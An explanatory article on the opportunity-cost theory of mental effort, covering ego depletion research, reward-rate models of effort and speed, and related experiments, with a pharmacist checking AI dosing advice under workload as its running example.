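# Mental effort as an opportunity cost, and the checking of AI advice under workload

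## What does it mean to call mental effort an opportunity cost?

The opportunity-cost account is a psychological theory of why some thinking feels like hard work. In economics, an opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that people give up by doing what they are doing. When someone spends an evening on a tax return, the opportunity cost is the value of the film they would otherwise have watched. Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth, Joseph Kable and Justin Myers applied the idea to the mind in a 2013 article, *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*. They proposed that the unpleasant feeling of mental effort is a signal about what else a person could be using their attention for at that moment. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory puzzles and memory tests, but the theory is also relevant to people whose job includes reviewing AI output.

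Suppose an AI system has processed a patient's record and recommends that a hospital pharmacist halve the dose of a blood thinner. The pharmacist can accept with a click, spend a minute looking up the latest kidney test, or spend ten minutes going through the whole chart. Nine more orders are waiting and the phone is ringing.

The recommendation is AI advice, an output that a person is free to follow or not. Checking means examining the evidence behind the recommendation before accepting or rejecting it, and it can be more or less thorough, as the one minute and the ten minutes show. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Neither term measures how much a person checks, since a pharmacist who checks nothing will still be right whenever the system is. Workload is the amount of work competing for a person's attention in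 a given period, here the nine orders and the phone. Psychologists also use "mental workload" more narrowly. *Feeling the force* (Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel, 2018), a brain-imaging study of fatigue, uses it for the demands of a single task plus the demands of keeping oneself functioning while tired.

Felt effort is the usually unpleasant experience of working hard mentally. It is distinct from how hard a person works and how well they perform. A tired pharmacist may feel that reading a chart takes more effort than it did in the morning, yet still read it as thoroughly. Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel note that performance drops only once people reach the limit of the effort they will accept. Felt effort is also distinct from difficulty. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) point out in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that making out a blurred picture can be difficult without being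 effortful.

Their review of the competing theories relies on a standard laboratory task, the N-back. Letters appear one after another, and the participant judges whether each matches the letter N places earlier. People rate the task as more effortful as N rises, and they choose the lower levels when they can. They give up money and even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. Yet throughout the session the same people also turn patterns of light into letters on a screen, which takes an enormous amount of information processing, and they feel no effort in doing so. So felt effort cannot simply measure how much processing the brain does. A theory has to explain why remembering letters feels like work when seeing them does not, and why the remembering gets worse as the session goes on.

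### The resource that runs down

The older answer was that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use, an idea psychologists call ego depletion. In *Ego Depletion*, Baumgart and Rahal describe one of the founding experiments, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998. Some participants had to eat radishes and resist the chocolate beside them. Others ate the chocolate, and a third group got no food. Everyone then worked on an unsolvable puzzle, and the radish group gave up soonest. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that resisting the chocolate had used up some of this store.

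In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues proposed blood glucose, the brain's main fuel, as the resource that willpower uses up. Kurzban, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had argued against that proposal for some years before the 2013 article. He set out his simplest argument, which is arithmetic, in a blog post, *Glucose Is Not Willpower Fuel* (2011). A person who eats 2,400 calories a day burns about 100 an hour. The brain uses a fifth of that, or one calorie every three minutes, for everything it does. Even if willpower doubled the brain's consumption, the extra would be a third of a calorie a minute, and reviewers of research on brain metabolism had concluded that ordinary mental work barely changes the brain's total consumption.

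Kurzban also went back to the 2007 data. In one study, about 100 people fasted for three hours and then watched a five-minute film, and half of them were told to ignore words that appeared on the screen. Glucose fell in that half. But their glucose had started unusually high, at 107.1 milligrams per decilitre against 97.7 in a separate sample of fasting students, so the fall may have been a return to normal. In the paper's further studies, where participants had not fasted, glucose did not fall after self-control. UPI (2010) reported his conclusion that the claim contradicted the study's own numbers. In a later experiment by Daniel Molden and colleagues, people rinsed their mouths with a sugar solution and spat it out. Kurzban's post *Wontpower* reports that the sugar rinse helped and a rinse with artificial sweetener did not. Since nobody swallowed the sugar, it could not have helped as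 fuel, but its taste may well have acted as a reward.

People offered more money exert more mental effort and do better on tasks that need control. This is another difficulty for the idea that effort draws on a limited store, because payment should not help once the store is empty. Christie and Schrater (2015), who do not favor the opportunity-cost account either, observe in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* that a pure limited-resource model has no mechanism for this effect.

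Energy may still matter to thinking. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* (2018) argues that all mental work needs fuel, and cites evidence that glucose improves memory and attention as well as self-control. It denies only that self-control is unique in this. But if all mental processes need the same fuel, that need cannot by itself explain why only some of them feel effortful.

In 2013 the behavioural effect itself, worse performance on a second task after a demanding first one, still looked fairly solid. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own meta-analysis of published studies had put it at d = 0.62, a gap of 0.62 standard deviations between two groups. A second meta-analysis, which corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, put the figure close to zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication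 in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, which did not reproduce the effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication's first task was too mild. In the original version, people formed a habit of crossing out every letter "e" and then had to override it, but the replication skipped the habit-forming step.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to address that sort of complaint. They had depletion specialists propose the tasks and the participating laboratories vet them. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of roughly the size the researchers had assumed (d = 0.30). The planned analysis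 excluded 30% of participants by criteria set in advance. When everyone was included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny (d = 0.08).

Researchers still disagree about ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the big test settled nothing. Baumeister and colleagues maintain in *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) that the effect is now well replicated, provided the first task is long and hard enough. They have also changed the theory, which now stresses that people conserve the resource before it runs out. The large trials do establish that a few minutes of laboratory self-control has little or no effect on performance in the next few minutes. This weakens the depletion theory, but Kurzban and colleagues designed the opportunity-cost account to explain the same drop in performance,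 and if the drop is tiny, both theories have less to explain.

### From limited processes to an unpleasant feeling

Their model starts from the fact that executive function, the set of processes that hold information in mind, direct attention and suppress habits, is general-purpose. The pharmacist can use working memory for a dose calculation, a phone call or weekend plans, but not for all of them at once. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau suggest why evolution might have left this limit in place. Different tasks share the same mental representations, which helps people apply what they learned in one task to another. But tasks interfere with each other when they use those shared representations at the same time, so it is better to do one at a time.

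Early vision, by contrast, works continuously at its own job, and no other task could use it. Using it to see therefore displaces nothing, so its opportunity cost is about zero. On this account, that is why seeing feels effortless. The account thus explains which mental processes should feel effortful, which the idea of a store of willpower did not.

When a mental process could serve several tasks, the mind has to set priorities, which requires some estimate of the value of the next-best use. Bermúdez, in *What is the feeling of effort about?*, describes an unconscious mechanism that compares expected costs with expected benefits and learns both from past rewards in similar situations. A person's average reward rate, the reward recently earned per unit of time, could serve as a rough gauge of the opportunity cost of time. The next-best use need not be work. Daydreaming has a special place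 in the 2013 model because it is immediately rewarding and always available, even in a bare laboratory cubicle.

The person is aware only of a feeling, not of the estimate. Bermúdez compares the feeling of effort with pain, thirst and hunger, which also push people to act when something has moved out of its proper range. In his account, the current activity comes to seem unattractive in proportion to its estimated cost, and the alternatives may become more noticeable. There is good evidence that the feeling is usually unpleasant. A meta-analysis by Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people and found a strong link between mental effort and negative feeling across populations and kinds of task, according to Simply Psychology's summary, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect*.

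In *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018), participants repeatedly rated their effort and discomfort during a hard memory task. Changes in the two ratings correlated at 0.46, which leaves most of the variation unshared. Effort ratings tended to fall during the task while discomfort rose, and discomfort predicted whether people would be willing to do the task again. If felt effort serves to move people on to better things, we would expect effort ratings to predict that willingness instead. Perhaps people asked about "effort" report how hard they are trying, and the signal in the model is closer to what they call discomfort. Either way, the result of an experiment on the theory depends a good deal on whether people are asked about effort or discomfort.

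In the last step, attention shifts. As felt effort rises, the person tends to withdraw some or all executive processes from the current task, and performance suffers. For Kurzban and colleagues, the feeling is only one of the costs and benefits that people weigh in deciding whether to continue. The pharmacist may finish the chart despite the effort because a bleeding patient would be far worse than a late order. A related theory, the expected value of control, mainly concerns how people decide how much control to apply. It proposes that they weigh the expected payoff of control against its cost.

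### A task worth 10 and a phone worth 6

Kurzban and colleagues illustrate the model with a smartphone. Suppose a task is worth 10 units to the person doing it, and using a nearby phone would be worth 6. The units stand for whatever the person values, such as money, amusement or progress towards a goal. The person should stay with the task, but the model implies that staying will still feel effortful because it means giving up the 6 units from using the phone.

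How effortful a task feels depends on what the feeling tracks. In the example, that could be the value of the alternative (6), the ratio of the alternative to the task (0.6), or the difference between them (4). Only the value of the alternative is an opportunity cost in the economist's sense, because the ratio and the difference also depend on the value of the task itself. An experimenter should expect different results depending on which of the three the feeling tracks.

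| Situation | Task | Phone | Alternative's value | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| More tempting phone | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Better-paid task | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 14 |
| Both worth twice as much | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0.6 | 8 |

A more tempting phone raises the alternative's value and the ratio but shrinks the difference. The difference therefore fits the account only if felt effort grows as the difference shrinks and the decision gets closer. All three candidates then predict that a more tempting phone makes the task feel harder. If effort instead grew with the difference, a more tempting phone would make the task feel easier, which is the opposite of what the account requires.

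The versions of the model make different predictions about pay. Doubling the value of the task leaves the alternative at 6, so felt effort should stay the same if it tracks opportunity cost in the strict sense, but fall if it tracks the ratio or the narrowness of the margin. If everything doubles in value, as it might on a day when every order in the pharmacy is urgent, felt effort should rise if it tracks the alternative's value, stay the same if it tracks the ratio, and fall if it tracks the narrowness of the margin, since the margin is now wider. Finding that people work harder for better pay therefore reveals little about the feeling, since every version of the model allows for that.

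### Doing both at once

In practice, people glance at the phone and carry on with the task, rather than doing only one or the other as described so far. The 2013 model allows for this by letting the person split executive processes between two tasks, with some loss.

Call the value of the first task U₁ and that of the second U₂. Full attention to the first yields U₁. Doing both yields only a fraction β of their summed values, or β(U₁ + U₂), because each interferes with the other. A β near 1 means hardly any interference, as with walking and chatting; a low β means that the two tasks need the same processes. Dividing attention pays when

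β(U₁ + U₂) > U₁.

Dividing both sides by U₁, and writing RU for the second task's value relative to the first (U₂/U₁), gives

β(1 + RU) > 1.

With β = 0.6 and a second task worth 0.8 of the first, the left side is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, so splitting attention is better than concentrating. If the second task is worth half as much as the first, the left side is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and concentrating is better. The break-even point is RU = 1/β − 1, which is about 0.67 for β = 0.6. When β is 0.5 or less, splitting is never better than concentrating, because the second task is by definition worth no more than the first.

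At this β, a phone worth 6 falls just short of justifying divided attention, because 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, which is less than 1. If the phone is worth 7, the result is 1.02, and the person should divide attention. Total value rises only from 10 to 10.2, but if the loss falls evenly on both activities, the yield of the original task drops from 10 to 6. A small change in the value of the alternative can thus lead a person to pay much less attention to the original task, and by the person's own values the switch is sensible. For the pharmacist, half-listening to the ringing phone might be worth it overall and still leave the chart badly read. That is an inference from the formula, which no one has measured in pharmacists, and it treats β as fixed however the person splits attention, which is surely too simple.

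The opportunity cost account also needs attention to be divisible to answer its most awkward objection, which comes from the N-back task. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau ask why remembering three letters back should feel harder than remembering two. Whatever else the participant could be doing, such as daydreaming or using a phone, is worth the same in both conditions. If felt effort reflects the value of the next-best activity, it should not change, but it rises steadily with N.

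The reply is that an easy version of the task leaves room for some daydreaming. Say that a full daydream is worth 6. If the 1-back leaves room for half of it and the 3-back for none, the participant forgoes 3 on the 1-back and 6 on the 3-back. This explains why felt effort rises with difficulty, but Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau suspect that it leaves the notion of opportunity cost "under-constrained". Their suspicion is reasonable, because nobody measures how much daydreaming each level of the N-back permits, and a theorist who can set that amount after seeing the ratings can fit almost any ratings.

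Some critics preferred to leave alternatives out of the explanation. *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013), a commentary on the original article, welcomed its shift from resources to motivation but took the simpler view that exerting control is costly in itself. This easily accounts for the N-back, because tasks that need more control are more costly. It says less about why control should be costly in the first place, which was half the puzzle. The two views make different predictions about the phone. If the cost lies in the control, replacing a dull phone with an exciting one may change what people choose to do but should leave the task feeling just as effortful. On the opportunity-cost account, the task should feel worse. *On task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs* is among the papers that have tested this experimentally, and its title states its conclusion.

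### Decline without depletion

Kurzban and colleagues' model has no store of mental resources that runs out, so it uses learning to explain why a task gets harder to stick at. People start a task with a guess about what it will bring and revise it as they go. As *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* summarises the model, the expected benefit of giving a task one's full processing falls with experience, the sense of its cost grows, and people feel this as fatigue. A laboratory task for a fixed fee is close to the worst case, since every further minute brings more of the same work and no more money.

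In the smartphone example, the task is worth 10 at the start and the phone 6, and with β at 0.6 the person concentrates. A quarter of an hour later, the task has proved dull and its estimated value has fallen to 8, while unread messages have raised the phone's to 7. Now β(1 + RU) is about 1.13, so the person splits their attention. Later still, the task is worth only 4 and the phone 8. Splitting would now yield 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, less than the phone alone, so the person drops the task and picks up the phone. These changes in value lead to good performance, then errors, then giving up, without any resource running out, though to an observer it would look exactly as if one had. Performance should recover as soon as the task becomes more valuable or the phone is taken away.

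*Possible explanations for opportunity costs of feeling too exhausted to do anything*, a LessWrong discussion, uses a thought experiment to distinguish two explanations of exhaustion. Someone has worked for eight hours and knows from experience that they will be too exhausted to do anything at home. Their employer asks them to do two more hours of the same work in exchange for leaving three hours early tomorrow. If their mental resources are gone, they cannot do it, but if exhaustion reflects a judgment about the alternatives, they can, because the offer is now their best option.

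If performance recovered after a raise in pay, that would have been decisive evidence against the 1998 resource theory. In the current version, people hold back part of the resource and might well spend it on a good enough offer, so a recovery no longer distinguishes the resource theory from the opportunity-cost account. A decline that better pay fails to reverse would be more revealing.

Some evidence of that kind comes from longer sessions. Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel point out that the experiments behind the 2013 model lasted around 20 minutes, whereas people at work concentrate for hours. In a study they cite by Gergelyfi and colleagues, participants solved Sudoku puzzles for two hours. Fatigue grew and performance fell, but neither followed changes in motivation, and varying the reward did nothing to stop the decline. In another study they cite, about a full working day of mental work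 reduced activity in part of the left frontal cortex during a test of impulsive choice, and people with larger reductions showed less self-control. Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel also ran a small experiment in which 16 participants did the N-back before and after either a tiring day in a helicopter simulator or a free day. After the tiring day, the difference in felt effort between the easy and hard levels shrank.

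These results are consistent with a real change in the brain after hours of work, and they are hard to explain by learning about values alone. Kurzban and colleagues had accepted that causes such as lack of sleep could produce a separate kind of fatigue, but they did not expect mental work itself to produce it.

Christie and Schrater try to combine the idea of a limited resource with that of opportunity costs. They suggest that the resource is glycogen, a stored form of glucose in the brain's support cells, which intense activity depletes and rest restores over some 20 minutes to several hours. They think the brain saves this reserve when the reward is low and uses it when the reward is high. Opportunity costs are then the special case where more than one task is available. The direct evidence for the reserve comes largely from animals; in one experiment, mouse optic nerves cut off from glucose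 kept working for up to 20 minutes while their glycogen ran down. The idea that human mental fatigue follows the same curve is only a reasonable guess.

For a pharmacist who reviews AI advice all day, the difference would be clearest at the end of a long shift, when the queue happens to empty. If checking feels effortful only because other orders are waiting, the next chart should immediately feel easy again, though some effort may remain because the pharmacist could be daydreaming instead. If ten hours of checking have also depleted something physical, the work will keep feeling hard until the pharmacist rests.

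## How does the value of lost time change how hard people think?

The opportunity-cost account is hard to test without knowing what the best alternative is worth. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how animals and machines learn from reward, replaces this value with the average reward rate, which an experimenter can calculate from what a person has just earned.

The idea comes from work on rats. *Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006) tries to explain how fast an animal works as well as what it chooses to do. In its model, a rat chooses an action, such as pressing a lever, poking its nose into the food tray or grooming, and how many seconds, τ, to spend on it. Acting faster takes more energy, so the model sets the cost of speed at C/τ, where C is a constant for that action. Halving the time doubles this cost. Acting slowly also has a cost, because the rat can do nothing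 else until the action is over. If the rat has been earning r units of reward per second, it gives up r × τ units during an action that lasts τ seconds. Niv and colleagues call this loss "the cost of sloth".

The best duration makes the sum of the two costs, C/τ + rτ, as small as possible. The slope of that sum, −C/τ² + r, is zero when

τ = √(C/r).

With C at 4 and r at 1, the rat should take 2 seconds. If r rises to 4, it should take 1 second. Richer surroundings should therefore speed up every action, including those that earn nothing. A hungry rat values each pellet more, so its r is higher, and it should hurry even its grooming to get back to the lever. That would explain why hungry rats do everything faster.

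Nair, Niyogi and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*, tested this prediction with a fishing game. Each press of a key caught a fish, and the price of fish changed every 12 or 13 seconds. In one half of the game, 3,000 units of game currency were worth £4, and in the other half only £0.50. Occasionally the fishing rod broke, and the player had to press a different key five times to mend it, for no pay. Twenty-one people in the laboratory and 90 online played both halves. On average they pressed faster when the price was higher, and 4 to 5% faster in the richer half. They also mended the rod faster in the richer half, which is more telling because the only reason to hurry an unpaid action was to get back to catching fish.

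Niv and colleagues also proposed that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals the average reward rate. The evidence for this is mixed. *Dopamine and reward-related vigor in younger and older adults* (Hird, Beierholm and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which a drug that raises dopamine strengthened the link between average reward and speed. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports that changing dopamine in healthy volunteers altered their vigor independently of opportunity cost. The prediction about speed could hold even if a different chemical signals the average reward rate.

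### Keeping a running average

Catching a fish with a key press takes no thought, so players lost nothing in accuracy by going faster. Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, asked what happens when hurrying can lead to mistakes. For this they needed an estimate of each person's average reward rate at every moment, and they updated it after each trial:

new r = (1 − α)^τ × old r + [1 − (1 − α)^τ] × R/τ

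R is the reward from the trial, τ is now the number of seconds since the last update, and α sets how quickly past rewards lose weight in the average. The formula blends the old average with the trial's reward rate, R/τ, and gives longer trials more weight. Otto and Daw found that an α of 0.0031 best fitted people's response times in their first experiment, and they used the same value for the other two.

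Suppose someone has been earning 8 cents a second and then wins 90 cents on a 5-second trial, or 18 cents a second. Since 0.9969 to the fifth power is about 0.985, the new average is 0.985 × 8 + 0.015 × 18, or 8.15 cents a second. If they had made a mistake and won nothing, it would have dropped to 7.88. A single trial barely moves the average. At this α, earnings lose half their weight in a little under four minutes, so r reflects the person's earnings over the last several minutes.

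### Faster answers and more mistakes

Otto and Daw recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs. Before each trial, participants saw how many cents a correct answer would earn. This amount drifted randomly between 5 and 95 cents, so rewards were higher in some periods than in others. Each session lasted a fixed 15 or 20 minutes, and participants completed as many trials as they could, so spending longer on one trial left less time for later ones.

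In the perceptual task, participants saw two squares filled with dots and had up to 600 milliseconds to decide which held more. A practice phase set the difficulty for each person. The analysis retained 32 people. In the response-conflict task, 50 people pressed a right-hand button for a green circle and a left-hand button for a blue one. The circle appeared on the same side as the correct button on three-quarters of the trials, so people got used to responding to its position. On the remaining quarter, they had to override that habit. In the task-switching experiment, 33 people saw a square and reported its colour or its pattern, depending on whether it was in the upper or lower half of the screen. The rule changed on half of the trials.

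In all three tasks, people answered faster and made more mistakes when their average reward rate was high. The effects were small. A rise of one standard deviation in average reward shortened responses by about 1%. In the dots task, the published coefficients imply that a typical 430-millisecond response became about 4 milliseconds shorter, while accuracy fell from roughly 65% to 61%. To check that they had not just tuned α until an effect appeared, Otto and Daw fitted it to half of the people in the dots task and found the same pattern in the other half.

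The researchers excluded anyone who missed more than 20 deadlines, which removed 5 of the 37 recruits in the dots task, 19 of 69 in the conflict task and 9 of 42 in the switching task. The results therefore come from people who could keep up with a very fast test. The people excluded may have been those who found the work most demanding.

### Withdrawn effort or plain haste?

Otto and Daw take the faster, less accurate answers as a sign that people withdrew mental effort when lost time was worth more. A simpler explanation is that participants traded accuracy for speed, as people can in many tasks. A participant who hurries will make more mistakes without concentrating any less, and spending less time on a problem is not a withdrawal of effort in the theory's sense unless the person also thinks less hard during that time.

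The drift diffusion model, a mathematical model of quick decisions, can help separate hurrying from concentrating less. In the model, evidence builds up at a speed called the drift rate until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Someone who merely hurries lowers the threshold, while someone who concentrates less should gather poorer evidence and so have a lower drift rate. In the dots task, a higher average reward rate went with both a lower threshold and a lower drift rate. Otto and Daw had not expected the fall in drift rate, and they suggest that it might reflect reduced effort.

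For the conflict task, they checked whether haste alone could explain the extra errors, since slower answers were more accurate on the trials where people had to override the habit. Average reward still predicted errors after they controlled for response time. Their coefficients imply that, for an answer of average speed, a one-standard-deviation rise in average reward lowered accuracy on these trials from about 78% to 73%, a much larger drop than answering a few milliseconds sooner would be expected to cause.

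Otto and Daw chose task switching because it seemed to involve no trade-off between speed and accuracy. At a given average reward rate, faster answers were more likely to be correct, so people had no obvious reason to accept more errors in order to answer faster. Yet when the average reward rate was high, they became both faster and less accurate. Otto and Daw tentatively conclude that people reflexively withdraw effort when time is more valuable, even when doing so doesn't benefit them. People who had been slowest to switch between rules in a practice phase also lost the most accuracy when the reward rate was high, as one would expect if control took more effort for them.

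The argument from task switching has a weakness. People's attention varies, and they are likely to be both fast and correct when they are attentive. That alone could make fast answers more accurate across trials and hide a trade-off between speed and accuracy that would appear if the same person tried to hurry. A stronger test would set different deadlines and see whether accuracy changed. The comparison at equal speed in the conflict task has a similar weakness, though the drop in accuracy there is large enough that haste probably doesn't explain all of it.

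Another possible explanation is that people judge a reward against recent ones. Fifty cents may seem like less after a run of nineties than after a run of tens. Li, Vriens and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, cite evidence that people put more effort into earning the same reward when their environment is poor in rewards. People might therefore slacken in a rich spell because the next reward seems disappointing, rather than because their time has become more valuable. Otto and Daw's experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the drifting rewards changed both the value of time and how the next reward compared with recent ones.

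Both explanations also imply that people should try harder when the current trial pays more. But in Otto and Daw's experiments, the reward on offer had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy in any of the three tasks, which Otto and Daw themselves find puzzling. *The Cost of Regulating Effort* (Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues, 2025) may explain part of this result. Across four experiments, people received cues about reward and difficulty that applied either to the next trial or to the next six, and they used the cues only when these applied to six. If adjusting effort is itself demanding, it may be worth doing for a spell that lasts minutes but not for a single answer. Nobody has checked whether this explains the missing effect. Hird and colleagues, using a simpler task, did find that people slowed down slightly when more money was at stake, as the theory predicts.

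### When is thinking worth the time?

Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, extend the same reasoning from speed to the choice of how to think. People can make many decisions either quickly, by habit or a rule of thumb, or more slowly, by working out the consequences. The slower method usually leads to better choices, and it is worth using when the extra reward it brings is greater than the extra time multiplied by the average reward rate.

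Suppose a quiz player earns 5 points on average by guessing from habit, and 8 by working out the answer, which takes 2 seconds longer. If the player has been earning 1 point a second, working out the answer gains 3 points but gives up 2, so the player should do it. In a game where the player earns 2 points a second, the same delay gives up 4 points, so the player should guess. The better choice changes because the player's time is worth more, even though the question is just as hard and working it out still adds 3 points.

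The appeal of the average reward rate is that it saves the mind a huge calculation. To know the true opportunity cost, a person would have to list everything else they could be doing and value each item, which would itself take time and thought. A running average requires only a record of past earnings. Boureau and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for the benefit of thinking, which they call controllability. It measures how much a person's choices affect what happens to them, for instance as the gap between the best available outcome and the average one. If every option leads to much the same result, there is no point in choosing carefully. They sum up the two shortcuts as

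net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward.

They offer this as a simplified picture, and its units do not match, because controllability is an amount of reward and the average is an amount of reward per second. To use it, you would have to multiply the average by the time the careful decision takes.

Li and colleagues designed a mental-arithmetic task that separately varies how much reward depends on answering correctly (controllability) and how high the average reward is (reward context). In some blocks, a correct answer to a problem that participants chose to attempt earned points 80% of the time, and in others only 20% of the time. Bonus points kept the average reward the same in both kinds of block. The average reward also differed between halves of the session, and was about a third higher in one than in the other. The researchers report that the 61 students' willingness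 to make an effort adapted to both controllability and reward context.

Boureau and colleagues describe three limits of the shortcut. It accounts only for the present, so a manager who followed it would not spend an afternoon training a struggling employee, even if the training would save months of trouble. It also assumes that, for a given stretch of time, a person gives a task either full attention or none. Finally, it does not cover effort that makes a person both faster and more accurate. In that case, people have more reason to think hard the more valuable their time is, because concentrating gets the job finished sooner.

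This last exception may help explain the results on age. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Seizing the opportunity*, varied the reward rate for children, adolescents, younger adults and older adults in two tasks, one of them task switching. Adolescents and young adults put in less effort when the reward rate was high, much as in Otto and Daw's experiments. Older adults put in more, apparently to collect rewards as quickly as possible, and children did the same to a lesser degree. A second experiment, with young adults only, suggested that differences in how hard people found the tasks did not cause this pattern.

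Both responses make sense if time has become more valuable, because people will cut corners when that saves time and concentrate when only concentrating does. But this flexibility is a problem for the theory, which can fit either result unless researchers establish beforehand which kind of effort a task rewards.

The effect of reward on speed in simple tasks seems to change less with age. Hird and colleagues asked 30 people aged 19 to 32 and 30 aged 66 to 75 to pick the odd one out of three symbols, with a time limit fitted to each person. A higher average reward rate sped up both groups by about the same amount. Older people may still be less flexible in how they think. *Metacontrol of decision-making strategies in human aging* reports that older people adapted their strategy less than younger people did to the size of the reward and the demands of the task, apparently more because of limited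 ability than limited motivation. This result is hard to reconcile with the eagerness that Devine and colleagues found, although the tasks were quite different.

### Urgency as a growing cost

A person who has started to think about a problem must also decide when to stop. Neuroscientists recording from animals during decisions have found a signal, called urgency, that grows over time and pushes the animal towards a choice even when the evidence is still weak. Puelma Touzel, Cisek and Lajoie (2022) propose in *Performance-gated deliberation* that this signal is the opportunity cost of the time already spent.

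Their rule compares the cost of committing with the cost of deliberating. The cost of committing is the reward a person can expect to lose by choosing now, while still unsure. It usually shrinks as evidence comes in. The cost of deliberating is the reward lost by waiting, which grows with every second. Under the rule, the person decides when the cost of deliberating reaches the cost of committing.

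Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. A person starts with even odds and gains 15 percentage points of confidence each second, so the expected loss from answering after t seconds is 0.5 − 0.15t. The person answers when this loss equals the value of the time spent. If time is worth 0.1 a second, that happens at 2 seconds, when the person is 80% sure. If time is worth 0.2 a second, it happens at about 1.4 seconds, when the person is about 71% sure. Raising the value of time therefore makes choices quicker and less accurate, the pattern Otto and Daw found, with no change in how well the person thinks.

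The rule is not always the best policy. In the case where time was worth less, waiting a third second would still have added 0.15 to the expected reward and used up time worth only 0.1. But the rule needs no elaborate learning and adapts quickly when conditions change, because the animal only has to keep track of how well it has been doing lately. Puelma Touzel and colleagues tested it on eight years of behaviour and brain recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had to guess the outcome of a process that unfolded during each trial, and the incentive to guess early changed from one block of trials to the next. The rule explained both their timing and their urgency signals better than the reward-maximising policy did. Two monkeys are a small sample, but the finding links opportunity cost to a signal that researchers can record in the brain.

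### Tiredness and boredom

An average reward rate explains why people work differently when rewards are plentiful than when they are scarce, but not why an unchanging task gets harder to bear. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, argue that a complete opportunity-cost theory has to specify what the alternatives are and why their value changes over time. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau had complained that this specification was missing.

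Agrawal and colleagues name two alternatives, both of which give up reward now for information that will bring more reward later. One is rest. While an animal is idle, a part of the brain called the hippocampus replays past experiences. In their theory, this replay lets the animal work out better choices without trying them, and fatigue signals that stopping to do this would be worthwhile. The other is to try something new, and boredom signals that this would be worthwhile.

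To model boredom, Agrawal and colleagues add a bonus to the value of each activity for what a person might learn from it. One standard formula for the bonus is √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the number of turns so far and nᵢ is the number spent on that activity. If someone has spent 9 turns on a task and 1 on an alternative, the bonus is about 0.7 for the task and 2.1 for the alternative. After 99 turns on the task and still 1 on the alternative, the bonuses are about 0.3 and 3.0. The alternative has become more attractive relative to the task, even though the rewards of both are unchanged. A person who follows this formula will eventually switch to the alternative, and later switch back.

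On fatigue, Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment in which William Helton and Paul Russell interrupted a long vigilance task. People who rested during the interruption did best afterwards, and those who carried on with the task did worst. Doing a different task also helped, and it helped more the less it had in common with the original. These results fit the idea that the mind needs time away from a task to process it, but they fit equally well with the idea that the task wears something out that only rest restores. If Agrawal and colleagues are right, better pay should be able to offset the decline, because it makes carrying on more valuable. It did not in the two-hour Sudoku study, which is evidence against their theory.

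### Does lost time cause the feeling?

The experiments above give good evidence that behaviour changes when lost time is worth more, but they don't show that the loss makes a task feel effortful. Nair and colleagues timed key presses, Otto and Daw timed answers and counted mistakes, and monkeys cannot rate their effort. Every rule in this section would work equally well in a machine that felt nothing. Agrawal and colleagues do connect opportunity costs to feelings, by proposing that fatigue and boredom are how we experience these costs. The model's success in predicting when people stop working would not confirm that hypothesis.

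We also cannot infer how unpleasant thinking feels from how hard people think. Someone who thinks less hard when rewards are high might report less effort than before simply because they are doing less, even if each bit of thinking has become more unpleasant. Their ratings would seem to contradict the theory but would not test it.

The value of lost time also differs from the value of other uses of attention. The 2013 model concerns competing uses of attention, but in Otto and Daw's experiments, people who took longer over one display of dots mainly lost the chance to look at more dots. When the average reward rate was high, they lost more reward by being slow, but the higher rate did not give them a better use for their working memory. To test the claim about felt effort, an experimenter would have to make the competing activity more valuable while keeping the task and people's performance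 on it the same, and then ask people how effortful the task felt.

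## How does this account differ from the expected value of control?

The opportunity-cost account concerns the feeling of mental effort, while the expected value of control concerns how the brain decides what to concentrate on and how hard. In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) propose that the brain estimates the reward from each degree of concentration, subtracts the cost, and picks the best. They think this calculation happens in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In an experiment they cite, activity there rose with both the money at stake and the difficulty of the task.

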